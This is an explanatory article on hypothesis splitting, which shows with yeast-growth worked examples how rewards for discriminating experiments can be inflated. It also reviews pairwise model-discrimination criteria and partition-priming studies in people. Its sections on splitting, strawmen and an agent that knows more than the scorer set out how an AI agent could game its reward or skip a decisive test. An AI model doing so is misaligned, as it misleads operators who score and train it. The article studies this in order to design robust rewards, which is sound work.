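# Hypothesis splitting: how dividing a rival into variants inflates rewards for discriminating experiments

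## Rewards for experiments that tell hypotheses apart

Hypothesis splitting means replacing one hypothesis in a list of competing hypotheses with several variants that predict the same or nearly the same results. It becomes a problem when the reward for an experiment depends on how well it separates the hypotheses on the list. Many common reward formulas also depend on how the list divides up the possibilities, so a longer list can bring a larger reward for the same experiment with the same outcome. The statistics behind this go back to the 1950s, but AI systems now write the hypotheses, choose the experiments and, in some training schemes, receive the reward.

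King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, uses the name "AI Scientist" only for a system that, with some autonomy, generates hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, interprets the results and revises its hypotheses. His earliest example is Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to tell them apart, ran the experiments and updated the probability of each hypothesis. A more recent system, *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), does something similar with large language models (LLMs). A smaller model writes candidate hypotheses in batches, and a larger one turns them into a primary hypothesis, some alternatives and a set of regions to search. The system picks experiments for which the hypotheses predict different results until its confidence passes a threshold, then switches to experiments that refine the mechanism it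 favours.

The operator of such an agent may want to score each experiment, either to train the agent or to rank its proposals. A discrimination reward is a score that increases with how well the experiment separated the rival hypotheses. A rival is any hypothesis that competes with the one the agent favours.

### Why not pay for confirmation?

A simpler scheme would reward the agent whenever an outcome agrees with its hypothesis. The agent could then collect rewards by running tests that its hypothesis would pass whether or not it is true. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason showed that people choose such tests too. He told people that the numbers 2-4-6 obeyed a hidden rule and let them propose other triples to work it out. Someone who guessed "rising by two" might propose 10-12-14 and be told that it fits. But the actual rule was "any increasing numbers", which 10-12-14 also fits, so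 the test could not distinguish between the two rules.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, had eleven LLMs play a version of this game. Models that more often proposed triples contradicting their current guess also found the hidden rule more often. That is only a correlation, but the researchers also gave the models instructions that psychologists had devised for people, such as to construct a triple opposite to the last one in some respect. With these instructions, the average success rate among the six models that reason at length before answering rose from 42% to 56%.

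Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge a complication in the Wason literature. A test that fits the current guess can still refute it if the true rule is narrower than the guess. So "try to prove yourself wrong" isn't quite the right instruction. The reward should depend on whether the hypotheses in play predict different outcomes, which is what a discrimination reward measures.

On their own, agents do not seem to strongly favor experiments that tell hypotheses apart. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), agents had to diagnose faults in 43 organisms, each with at least one available experiment that could separate the true fault from an alternative. Of the 6,596 experiments they ran before committing to a diagnosis, 24.1% separated the two, compared with 19.2% expected from choosing at random among the available experiments.

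The ideal of an experiment that tells hypotheses apart is older than any of these systems. In *Strong Inference*, Platt (1964) urged scientists to devise alternative hypotheses, design and run a crucial experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude one or more of them, and repeat the process with whatever remained. He took the emphasis on several hypotheses from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who thought that a scientist with a single explanation grows fond of it and begins to force the facts to fit. There is also an economic argument for such experiments. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) expects AI to make hypotheses abundant while specimens, instruments and beam time stay scarce, so laboratories will need a way to choose among tests, with information gain as one criterion.

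### Hypotheses, probabilities and partitions

Suppose a yeast culture has stopped growing, and exactly one of two hypotheses is true. Hypothesis A is that the culture has run out of a nutrient, and hypothesis B is that a contaminant is poisoning it. The test is to add the nutrient. A predicts that growth will resume, and B predicts that it will not.

A hypothesis, for present purposes, is a claim that assigns probabilities to the outcomes of experiments. The probability that hypothesis h assigns to outcome y is the likelihood, written p(y | h). The prior, p(h), is the probability of the hypothesis before the test. The posterior, p(h | y), is its probability afterwards, and Bayes' rule connects the three:

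p(h | y) = p(h) × p(y | h) / p(y)

Here p(y) is the overall probability of the outcome, the average of the likelihoods weighted by the priors. If A and B each have a prior probability of 1/2 and the test never errs, then after renewed growth is observed, the probability of A is 1 and the probability of B is 0.

A partition is a set of mutually exclusive hypotheses that together cover all the possibilities. A and B form one by assumption. Dividing B by contaminant (copper, zinc, a detergent and so on) produces a finer partition, called a refinement of the first, which covers the same possibilities with more hypotheses.

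### Five ways to score a test

The crudest score is the elimination count, the number of listed hypotheses that the outcome rules out:

elimination count = N before − N after

N is the number of hypotheses not yet ruled out. In the yeast example the count is 2 − 1 = 1, whatever the test result. With noisy measurements, few hypotheses reach a probability of exactly zero, so anyone who uses this score also needs a threshold below which a hypothesis counts as ruled out.

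The version-space score puts the same two numbers into a ratio. "Version space" is a term from machine learning for the set of hypotheses still consistent with the evidence, and the score is

log2(N before / N after)

which for the yeast is log2(2/1) = 1 bit. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally probable. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) uses this formula to track how much people and models learn from each test of an unfamiliar machine. Neither this score nor the elimination count takes any notice of how probable the hypotheses were.

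Shannon entropy does. It measures the uncertainty in a whole set of probabilities:

H = −Σ p(h) log2 p(h)

The sum runs over the listed hypotheses. Entropy is 1 bit when two hypotheses each have probability 1/2, and 0 when a single hypothesis is certain. The yeast test therefore removes 1 bit of entropy.

That figure is available only after the outcome. To choose between tests beforehand, an agent needs the average reduction over the outcomes it might see, weighted by their probability. This is the expected information gain:

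EIG = H(prior) − Σ p(y) × H(posterior after y)

The same quantity is the mutual information between hypothesis and outcome, which can also be computed from the likelihoods:

EIG = Σ Σ p(h) × p(y | h) × log2( p(y | h) / p(y) )

where the double sum runs over hypotheses and outcomes. In the yeast example two combinations are possible, A with growth and B without. Each has probability 1/2 and contributes 1/2 × log2(1 / 0.5), so the total is 1 bit. The second form is useful for intuition. A test scores well when its outcome is hard to predict overall but easy to predict for anyone who knows which hypothesis is true. A coin toss scores nothing, since every hypothesis about the yeast leaves it equally uncertain.

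Last comes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from prior to posterior, a measure of how far an outcome moved the probabilities:

KL = Σ p(h | y) × log2( p(h | y) / p(h) )

The yeast test raises the probability of one hypothesis from 1/2 to 1. The other hypothesis falls to 0 and adds nothing to the divergence, which is therefore log2(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit.

So the test is worth one elimination, or 1 bit on each of the other four measures. This agreement depends on equal priors and an error-free test. Suppose that A starts at a probability of 0.9, that the test errs one time in ten, and that growth fails to resume. Bayes' rule then lowers A's probability to 0.5. No hypothesis has been eliminated, so the elimination count is 0. Entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1, so the entropy reduction is negative. The divergence is 0.74 bits, because the probabilities changed a lot. The expected information gain,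 computed before the test, was 0.21 bits.

Averaged over both outcomes, the entropy reduction and the divergence both equal that 0.21, as they always do when the average is computed with the agent's own probabilities. They differ only in realised gain, the score computed once the outcome is known. A designer who rewards realised gain has to decide whether to penalise or reward an experiment that turns confidence into doubt. The divergence also rewards changes in belief that move away from the truth. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), which proposes a broader notion of epistemic gain, warns that a change in belief is not necessarily progress.

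### From Lindley to language models

O'Reilly's textbook section *Reference posterior distributions* traces these measures to I. J. Good, who in 1950 treated the logarithm of a likelihood ratio as the information an observation gives for discriminating between two hypotheses. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler took the average of that quantity in 1951. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, combined Shannon's theory with a prior over the unknown quantity to obtain the expected information gain, a number for the experiment as a whole. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) records that statisticians came to use "Lindley's measure" widely, including for optimal designs.

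Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, found no universal agreement on what qualifies as a measure of an experiment's information and proposed minimal requirements. Any measure that meets them in effect measures how much the likelihood ratios between hypotheses vary. If two hypotheses make identical predictions, their likelihood ratio is one whatever the result, so on this view the experiment gives no information about which is true.

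Lindley designed his measure for experimenters who want knowledge about the world and have no particular decision to make. The drawback, as *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out, is that a measurement can distinguish two models without changing what anyone does, because both recommend the same intervention. If copper and zinc poisoning call for the same cure, a test that separates them has a positive information gain but little practical use.

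Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply these scores to LLM agents. *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations* (2025) scores a yes/no question by the share of remaining possibilities that each answer would leave, and an even split scores highest. Others use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to act in ways that earn a higher numerical reward. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model playing Twenty Questions partly by expected information gain. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity, computed over a fixed list of hypotheses with a uniform prior, which gives each hypothesis the same probability. *ECHO* (Nath, Anindho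 and Krishnaswamy, 2026) trains a model to identify a secret number, and the largest part of the model's reward is the fraction of remaining candidates that each question eliminates.

What counts as one candidate is clear when the candidates are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, but less clear when they are scientific hypotheses. Platt describes a 1958 conference at which the physicist Leo Szilard scolded biologists for doing experiments without thinking first. Szilard said that if they considered how a cell could possibly make proteins, they would find "only about 5 different ways, not 50". He assumed that everyone in the room would count the ways alike.

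### Splitting and strawmen

Suppose an agent favours hypothesis A, that growth stopped because a nutrient is missing, and lists poisoning, B, as the rival. Before running the test, it replaces B with separate entries for poisoning by copper, by zinc, by detergent and so on. All of these variants predict that adding the nutrient will not help. The agent adds the nutrient, growth resumes, and the variants are all refuted. The agent has learned exactly what it would have learned about A from the original list, but a score computed from the longer list may show more rivals refuted or more uncertainty removed. Whether it does depends on the score and on the prior. A conserved prior divides B's probability among the variants, whereas a uniform prior gives each variant as much probability as A. A reward that does not change when a rival is split in this way has the property of split invariance.

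Refining a hypothesis is legitimate. Platt's procedure ends with making "subhypotheses" out of whatever survives, and a chemist who plans to test for copper next has good reason to list copper separately. The problem arises when a scheme rewards an experiment for distinctions it didn't test.

An agent can also split a hypothesis without trying to game the reward. An LLM that writes hypotheses in batches can easily write the same one several times in different words, and variants take almost no effort to produce. Instructions to agents can also make the number of variants matter. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design experiments on chemical reactions, prompts them to prefer experiments that are informative for many mechanisms at once, which is sensible as long as the mechanisms really differ.

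Near-copies, variants whose predictions differ slightly, can also waste experiments even when no reward is involved. In *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (Cang, 2026), two AI agents searched for an unknown equation whose curve contained a narrow peak that the starting data missed. One agent, running on GPT-6.1-Sol, usually measured close to where its three leading equations disagreed most. Before it reached the peak region, the largest disagreement among these equations was typically smaller than the noise in a single measurement. The agent entered that region in 1 of 32 trials and never recovered the peak, whereas random sampling would have entered it in 82% of trials. The leading equations were nearly the same and almost none of them contained a peak, so removing the duplicates would have fixed only one of the two problems.

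Unlike splitting, a strawman adds a rival that is easy to refute because nobody had reason to believe it, for instance that the yeast stopped growing because someone in the next room was whistling. Refuting it adds one to the elimination count, the same as refuting a serious competitor. An honest prior prevents much of this inflation, since a hypothesis with almost no probability carries almost no uncertainty to remove. The same check can miss splitting, which adds rivals that may all be credible, such as poisoning and poisoning by copper. A judge has to compare the rivals' predictions with one another to detect splitting, and ask whether anyone had grounds to believe a rival before the test to detect a strawman.

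## A two-way test in which one rival is divided into sixteen

In the earlier yeast test, A (a missing nutrient) and B (a contaminant) each start at a probability of 1/2, and adding the nutrient restores growth only if A is true. We can split B into sixteen variants, B1 to B16, each with a different contaminant. All sixteen predict that growth will not resume, so this test cannot distinguish between them. The flask, the nutrient and the two possible results are unchanged. The yeast figures below and the later example with ten hypotheses are calculated from the definitions of the scores, not taken from a published source.

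### Recomputing the scores

The two scores that ignore probability change as soon as the rival is divided. If growth resumes, all sixteen variants are eliminated, so the elimination count rises from 1 to 16. If growth does not resume, only A is eliminated and the count is still 1. The version-space score is log2(17/1) = 4.09 bits when growth resumes and log2(17/16) = 0.09 bits when it doesn't.

The other scores need a prior over the seventeen hypotheses. The probability of a union of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities, an axiom that Chakraborty (2024) calls finite additivity in *Eclectic Notes on Uncertainty, Information, and Classical Dynamics*. B is true exactly when one of its variants is true, so the sixteen probabilities must add up to 1/2, as they do under a conserved prior. If the variants are equally probable, each gets 1/32.

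Entropy before the test is then

H = 1/2 × log2(2) + 16 × 1/32 × log2(32) = 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 bits

If growth resumes, A is certain and entropy falls by 3 bits to 0. If growth does not resume, the probability of each variant rises from 1/32 to 1/16, and entropy rises by 1 bit to log2(16) = 4 bits. The two results are equally probable, so the expected information gain is 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × (−1) = 1 bit, the same as before the split.

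The Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't change, because the probabilities of exact copies rise or fall in the same proportion as that of the hypothesis they replace. If growth resumes, the divergence is 1 bit, as before. If growth does not resume, each of the sixteen variants doubles in probability, so the divergence is 16 × 1/16 × log2(2), again 1 bit.

Now suppose the scorer uses a uniform prior over the list, so A and each variant have probability 1/17. Entropy starts at log2(17) = 4.09 bits. It falls by the full 4.09 bits if growth resumes, and by 4.09 − 4 = 0.09 bits if it does not. The divergence is the same as the entropy drop in each case. But growth now has a probability of only 1/17, so the expected gain is 1/17 × 4.09 + 16/17 × 0.09 = 0.32 bits.

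| Score | A and B only, either result | Conserved prior, growth resumes | Conserved prior, no growth | Conserved prior, average | Uniform prior, growth resumes | Uniform prior, no growth | Uniform prior, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination count | 1 | 16 | 1 | 8.5 | 16 | 1 | 1.88 |
| Version-space score (bits) | 1 | 4.09 | 0.09 | 2.09 | 4.09 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Entropy drop (bits) | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 4.09 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
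| Kullback–Leibler divergence (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.09 | 0.09 | 0.32 |

The averages weight each result by the probability that the prior gives it.

### Why the average survives and the realised drop does not

Shannon entropy has a grouping property: the uncertainty over a detailed list equals the uncertainty over its groups, plus the uncertainty inside each group weighted by the group's probability. This is one of three conditions that together determine the entropy formula, up to the choice of unit. For the yeast it reads

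H(A, B1, …, B16) = H(A, B) + p(B) × H(variants, given B)

or 3 = 1 + 1/2 × 4. The 1 is the uncertainty that the test addresses. The other 2 bits are uncertainty about which contaminant is in the flask, if there is one.

When growth resumes, those 2 bits disappear along with B, and a scorer who rewards the realised entropy drop includes them in the reward, although all the agent has learned about contaminants is that the question no longer arises. When growth does not resume, p(B) rises to 1 and the 2 bits become 4, so the agent loses 2 bits for a question it never tried to answer. Under Bayes' rule, the expected probability of B after the test equals its probability before, so the two effects cancel on average.

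### What the uniform prior does to the hypotheses themselves

Under the uniform prior, the probability of a contaminant rises from 1/2 to 16/17, or 94%, before any experiment is run. The usual justification for this prior is the principle of indifference, which Chakraborty describes as treating all outcomes as equally likely when there is no reason to believe in a bias. That is reasonable for a die, but with a list of hypotheses it makes the probabilities depend on how the list's writer divided them. Both people and language models nevertheless tend to spread probability this way.

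Halpern and Pucella work through a similar mistake with coins in *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods*. Alice's coin has two heads, Bob's is fair, and someone tosses one of them and gets heads. One measure of the evidence for a hypothesis divides its likelihood by the sum of the likelihoods of all the listed hypotheses, which equals the posterior from a uniform prior. Heads then gives Alice's coin a weight of 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

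In the next version, Alice also owns a coin that lands heads three times in four, and nobody knows which of her two coins she handed over. Splitting her hypothesis in two gives weights of 4/9 for her two-headed coin, 3/9 for her biased one and 2/9 for Bob's. Alice's total is 7/9, so the evidence for her seems stronger than before, even though heads is less likely with her new coin than with her old one.

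Halpern and Pucella show that the weight of 7/9 leads to wrong conclusions. If the prior probability of Alice's coin is 1%, then plugging 7/9 into the updating rule for two hypotheses gives a posterior of 7/205, or 3.4%. Yet even if Alice's coin were certain to be two-headed, the posterior would be only 2.0%. They instead compute the weight separately for each coin that Alice might have used and report the range, here 3/5 to 2/3. Splitting the hypothesis can then widen the range, but it can't raise the weight above that of the best-supported variant.

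### An agent that knows more than the scorer

The uniform prior lowers the expected gain from 1 bit to 0.32, which looks like a penalty for splitting. But it is a penalty only for an agent that shares the scorer's probabilities. Suppose that the agent is 95% sure that the yeast lacks a nutrient, perhaps because it has read the supplier's notes on the growth medium, while the scorer still starts from 1/2. Without the split, the agent can expect a reward of 1 bit, since both results pay 1. After the split, it expects

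- conserved prior, entropy drop: 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × (−1) = 2.8 bits
- uniform prior, entropy drop or divergence: 0.95 × 4.09 + 0.05 × 0.09 = 3.9 bits
- conserved prior, divergence: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 1 bit

If the agent gives A a probability of q, the entropy drop with a conserved prior gives an average reward of 4q − 1 bits. This is more than 1 bit whenever q is above 1/2, so any agent that finds A more likely than the scorer does can gain by splitting B. With a uniform prior, the average reward is about 4q + 0.09 bits, and splitting B raises it whenever q is above 0.23. The agent can therefore gain from the split even if it thinks A is probably false.

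The inflation also has no natural limit. With n variants, equal shares and a conserved prior, the expected entropy drop is 1 + (q − 1/2) × log2(n) bits. An agent with q = 95% therefore gains another 0.45 bits each time it doubles the number of contaminants on the list. If it had been confident in B instead, it could have inflated the reward in the same way by splitting A.

Protections that work only on average generally have this weakness. The scorer's average weights the 3 and the −1 equally, but the culture has either run out of a nutrient or it hasn't, so the agent collects only one of the two amounts. *Designing Test Information and Test Information in Design* (2019) makes a related objection to choosing experiments by expected entropy, which averages over both hypotheses although usually only one is true. The paper notes that such a criterion can favour one design when another is uniformly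 better at leading to the right conclusion.

Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of the news in some decision problem. They prove that a measure is valid exactly when it meets three conditions: news never carries negative information, news that leaves beliefs unchanged carries none, and the expected total does not depend on the order in which news arrives. The realised entropy drop fails the first condition, as the −1 shows. The Kullback–Leibler divergence meets all three. Frankel and Kamenica call it "coupled" with entropy because it equals the entropy drop on average.

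They also show that the valid measures are the only payment schemes that never give anyone a reason to delay revealing information. With the split yeast list, an agent that thinks A has less than a 1 in 4 chance does have such a reason. It expects a negative entropy drop from the nutrient test, so it does better by skipping the test, even though the test would settle the question.

Frankel and Kamenica take the list of states and the prior as given, so using a valid measure doesn't solve the whole problem. The divergence is as valid for seventeen hypotheses as for two. If the scorer resets the prior to uniform after the split, the reward for renewed growth rises from 1 bit to 4.09 bits.

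### Splitting a minority view

Splitting can also raise the expected gain, even when the agent knows nothing the scorer doesn't. For an error-free test with two possible results, the expected gain depends only on the prior probability of each result, and it is highest, at 1 bit, when the two are equally likely. A and B already had equal probability, so splitting B under a uniform prior could only make them unequal and lower the expected gain.

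Start instead with ten equally likely hypotheses, of which nine predict growth and one, call it K, predicts none. The sides hold 0.9 and 0.1, and the expected gain is

0.9 × log2(1 / 0.9) + 0.1 × log2(1 / 0.1) = 0.47 bits

If we divide K into nine exact copies and reset the prior to uniform, the list has eighteen entries, nine on each side, and the same test has an expected gain of 1 bit. Under a conserved prior, the nine copies would share K's probability of 0.1, and the expected gain would stay at 0.47 bits.

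The change is large enough to reverse a choice between experiments. Suppose a different test would separate five of the original hypotheses from the other five. Its expected gain on the original list is 1 bit, which makes it clearly a better choice than the test that singles out K. After the split, the side with K holds thirteen entries and the other side five, so the expected gain falls to 0.85 bits. An agent that chooses by expected gain now runs the test that singles out K, although under the original probabilities that test's expected gain is less than half that of the other.

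Some comparisons are not vulnerable to splitting. Lindley used his measure to compare certain pairs of experiments without reference to a prior. If one experiment is at least as informative as another under every prior, as an error-free nutrient test is compared with a noisy one, then shifting probability by adding exact copies of a hypothesis cannot reverse their order. This does not hold for the two tests on the list of ten, since each is better under some priors.

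### Near-copies and the chain rule

So far, the variants have made identical predictions. A laboratory can of course distinguish copper from zinc with another test, and at that point the agent can earn rewards for the distinction. The chain rule for mutual information separates the two kinds of gain:

I(class, variant; X) = I(class; X) + I(variant; X | class)

Here "class" is A or B, "variant" is the particular contaminant, and X is the result of a test or series of tests. The first term on the right is the information X gives about A versus B, and the second is the information X gives about the contaminant once the class is known. For exact copies, the second term is zero, and because the prior is conserved, the expected gain does not change.

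For near-copies the second term is positive, but it cannot exceed the uncertainty that the split created, which under the conserved prior is 1/2 × 4 = 2 bits. An agent that runs the nutrient test and then keeps testing for contaminants can therefore expect up to 3 bits in total, against 1 bit on the original list. The 2 bits are an average, since identifying the contaminant yields 4 bits if growth does not resume, and there is nothing more to learn if it does. Under the uniform prior, the later tests can yield up to 16/17 × 4 = 3.76 bits on average.

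This ceiling depends little on how similar the variants are. Suppose that eight of the contaminants rule out growth completely, while the other eight allow it one time in ten after the nutrient is added. One nutrient test then earns only 0.026 bits for telling the two groups apart, but if the agent can repeat the test on fresh samples, the total reward approaches 0.5 bits. If the second group allowed growth one time in a hundred, the agent would need many more samples, but the limit would still be 0.5 bits. Making the variants more similar therefore slows the agent down without reducing the total it can collect, so it does little to prevent inflated rewards when experiments are easy to repeat.

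A chemist who must clean the flask may well want those extra bits. But an operator who meant to reward only a decision between A and B is now also rewarding the agent for identifying the variant, and the agent chose how many variants to list.

### Scores that add up pairs

Another family of scores compares hypotheses two at a time. Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues (2018), in *GPdoemd*, review several of these, which engineers use to choose between mathematical models of a process. What is possibly the earliest, from Hunter and Reiner in 1965, adds up the squared differences between predictions. For a single measured quantity, leaving out a scaling factor, it is

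D = Σ (f_i − f_j)², summed over all pairs of models

where f_i is the prediction of model i. Write 1 for growth and 0 for no growth. With A and B alone there is one pair, and D = 1. After the split there are 136 pairs. The 16 that include A contribute 1 each, and the 120 that pair one contaminant with another contribute 0, so D = 16. No prior enters the formula, so conserving the prior can't help.

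If every available experiment separates A from B equally well, multiplying all their scores by 16 doesn't change their ranking. But splitting B into sixteen copies can change the ranking when there is a third hypothesis, C. Before the split, a test that singles out B and a test that singles out A each separate two pairs of hypotheses. Afterwards, the first separates 32 pairs and the second only 17. The agent will therefore tend to run tests that single out the hypothesis with the most copies.

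A later criterion, by Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti, accounts for noise but also leaves the pairs unweighted. If the models have no uncertain parameters, its formula gives each pair 1 point plus half the squared difference between the two predictions, measured in standard deviations of the noise. With A and B one standard deviation apart, the score is 1.5. After the split it is 144, of which 120 points come from pairs of contaminants that the test cannot separate. Designers use the criterion to compare experiments on a fixed list of models, where the constant 1 point per pair doesn't affect the comparison. It would be a very bad reward for an agent that writes its own list, because the agent could raise its score by splitting a model into variants.

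Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, weighted the pairs. They started from the expected fall in entropy over the models, which *Active Discrimination Learning for Gaussian Process Models* (2022) calls the most common Bayesian criterion for this purpose. Computing it exactly requires a difficult integral, as Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, explain, so Box and Hill maximised an upper bound on it:

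D = Σ p_i p_j × [KL(i, j) + KL(j, i)], summed over all pairs

KL(i, j) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcomes that models i and j predict, and p_i and p_j are the models' current probabilities. The divergence is infinite for an error-free test, so suppose that the nutrient test errs one time in ten. The bracket for A and B is then 5.07 bits and the weight is 1/2 × 1/2, which gives D = 1.27 bits. After the split there are sixteen such pairs, each with a weight of 1/2 × 1/32 = 1/64, so the total weight is still 1/4 and D is still 1.27 bits. Pairs of contaminants add nothing because their predictions are the same. With a uniform prior over the seventeen models, the total weight would be 16/289 and D would fall to 0.28 bits.

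*When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (2026) uses the Box–Hill criterion as a baseline for choosing experiments. The paper shows that in a simple linear model with equal noise in all directions, the criterion reduces to the squared difference between two predictions, divided by the noise variance.

D also has weaknesses. The expected information gain of the noisy nutrient test is 0.53 bits, less than half of the bound. Meeter and colleagues found it strange to maximise an upper bound rather than a lower one. They also warned that hypotheses the data have almost ruled out can dominate the sum if their predictions are extreme enough. A strawman can therefore easily inflate D. For example, a rival with a probability of 0.001, whose prediction lies 100 noise standard deviations from everyone else's, adds about 14 bits to D, but refuting or confirming it reduces entropy by only 0.011 bits on average.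 The weights therefore protect against copies of B, but do little to protect against an improbable rival with an extreme prediction.

Olofsson and colleagues report an argument over whether such criteria should reward separating groups of models. Michalik and colleagues complained in 2010 that the Box–Hill and Buzzi-Ferraris criteria reward "lumping", because they can give the highest score to an experiment that separates clusters of models but not the models within each cluster. Buzzi-Ferraris replied that separating groups completely can be better than separating many models partially. For someone worried about splitting, lumping is desirable when the clusters consist of near-copies.

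Their alternative score gives each model a weight that shrinks when other models predict the same thing, then averages the weights using the prior. If the models are equally complex, a test that separates A from B perfectly scores 1 on the original list. When B is replaced by sixteen exact copies that share its original prior, the score falls to 0.53, because each copy has a weight of only 1/16. An agent rewarded by this score would do better to merge its rival hypotheses or look for tests that separate the contaminants.

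### Squares instead of logarithms

Some designers prefer to measure uncertainty by 1 − Σ p², one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. Ellerman (2013), in *Information as Distinctions*, calls this logical entropy and interprets it as the chance that two hypotheses drawn at random according to their probabilities differ. It is therefore also a weighted count of pairs. In Frankel and Kamenica's framework, it has the same decision-theoretic justification as Shannon entropy and is coupled with the squared distance between prior and posterior.

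With A and B at 1/2 each, logical entropy starts at 0.5 and the test takes it to 0. After the split, with a conserved prior, it starts at 0.73. It falls to 0 if growth resumes and rises to 0.94 if it does not, so the expected drop is

0.73 − 1/2 × 0 − 1/2 × 0.94 = 0.27

Unlike expected information gain, this score changes on average even though the average posterior equals the prior. Logical entropy weights the uncertainty inside B by the square of B's probability. The test moves that probability from 1/2 to either 0 or 1, so the average of its square rises from 1/4 to 1/2, and uncertainty about the contaminant appears to increase. Shannon entropy weights the uncertainty inside B by the probability itself, whose average stays at 1/2.

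A designer who wants to keep the squares can apply them to the outcomes instead. Before the test, growth and no growth each have a probability of 1/2, so the logical entropy of the outcome is 0.5. Once the hypothesis is known, the outcome is certain and its entropy is 0. The difference is 0.5 for both the original list and the split one, because dividing a hypothesis's prior among exact copies doesn't change the predicted probability of growth. Olofsson and colleagues' criterion has this form. It subtracts the average entropy of the models' separate predictions from the entropy of their weighted mixture, using a different entropy formula for computational convenience. However, they leave the choice of weights to the user, who has to make sure that the copies' weights add up to the original hypothesis's weight.

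### Four requirements for split invariance

A reward can satisfy any of the following requirements and still fail another.

The priors of the sixteen variants have to sum to the prior of the original rival, which rules out a uniform prior over all seventeen hypotheses. This requires a record of which hypotheses came from which, because a scorer who receives only a list of seventeen explanations can't tell whether sixteen of them used to be one.

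The reward should also stay the same when a hypothesis is split into exact copies, for every result and not merely on average. The Kullback–Leibler divergence meets this requirement if the prior is conserved. The realised entropy drop meets it only on average, which an agent with better information can exploit. The drop in 1 − Σ p² over hypotheses fails even on average. The elimination count also fails, unless the scorer merges the copies first.

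Merging identical copies is not enough if the agent can make them slightly different. As the variants' predictions approach one another, the reward should also approach what the undivided hypothesis would have earned. Suppose a scorer removes exact duplicates and then applies a uniform prior. If the sixteen contaminants predict renewed growth with probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.016, no two are identical, so the scorer keeps all sixteen. The expected gain is about 0.3 bits, whereas a single hypothesis B with the average prediction would have given nearly 1 bit. With a conserved prior, differences this small barely affect the expected gain from any one test.

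Rewards for distinctions within a class can still add up over many tests, so the last requirement is that the agent receive none. In terms of the chain rule, the scorer keeps I(class; X) and drops I(variant; X | class), which amounts to scoring by class. Expected information gain over the full list fails this requirement even with a conserved prior, because 2 further bits are available for identifying the contaminant. Someone must define the classes, preferably not the agent that collects the reward, and the right classes depend on the experiment's purpose. If copper and zinc call for different cures, they belong in different classes, and a test that separates them should be rewarded.

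## People whose probabilities follow the list of options they are shown

The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle of indifference, the usual justification for a uniform prior. His *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) also shows that giving equal probability to possibilities one has no reason to rank can lead to contradictions. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the size or population of any country has to guess where a certain man lives. They have no reason to favour any of France, Great Britain and Ireland over the others, so all three are equally probable. The British Isles, made up of Great Britain and Ireland, are then twice as probable as France. But the guesser also has no reason to favour France over the British Isles, which makes those two equally probable.

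Keynes proposed to apply the principle of indifference only to alternatives that nobody can divide further into alternatives of the same form. This rule excludes the British Isles, because they divide into Great Britain and Ireland. It helps less with scientific hypotheses, because few of them have a smallest unit. For example, poisoning by copper divides into poisoning by copper sulphate, by copper chloride and so on.

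With the sixteen contaminants, the scorer applied the principle mechanically, and A's probability fell from 1/2 to 1/17. People seem to make a milder version of the same mistake, and a change of wording can be enough to cause it.

### Sunday against the other six days

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, used two wordings to ask people how likely the same event was, such as next Sunday being the hottest day of its week. "Will Sunday be hotter than any other day?" suggests two possibilities, that it will or it won't, and an equal split gives 1/2. "Will the hottest day be Sunday?" suggests seven possibilities, one for each day, and an equal split gives 1/7.

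In their first study, 94 people answered three questions of this kind. Among those who saw the many-way wording, 49% gave the equal share for the longer list, compared with 19% of those who saw the two-way wording. To check whether the many-way wording simply lowers people's estimates, whatever the number of possibilities, another study had 42 people estimate the chance that the warmest day would fall on a weekday, where counting days gives 5/7. The many-way wording raised the mean answer from 61% to 72%.

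The effect also appeared when people had relevant information. After reading part of a recommendation letter, 73 people estimated the chance that a job applicant would get an offer. The median estimate was 40% with the two-way wording and 23% with the many-way wording. In the last study, 144 people chose between a safe payment and a bet that a particular stock would rise more than any other in the Dow Jones index. With the two-way wording, 23% chose the bet, compared with 11% with the many-way wording. This difference was significant at the 5% level in a one-tailed test, but would narrowly have missed significance in a two-tailed test.

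In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) compiled these figures and repeated the four studies with 603 American adults online. They registered their plan in advance. Each participant answered every question; 300 participants saw the two-way wording and 303 saw the many-way wording. Each cell of the table gives the two-way figure first. The p-values come from a rank test, except for the bet, where they come from a comparison of proportions.

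| Question | Equal share | Median answer | Mean answer | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% / 14% | 24% / 15% | 32% / 27% | 0.013 |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse title | 50% / 14% | 20% / 15% | 28% / 25% | 0.021 |
| IBM is the best of 30 stocks | 50% / 3% | 10% / 5% | 20% / 18% | 0.092 |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 50% / 71% | 60% / 71% | 57% / 67% | under 0.001 |
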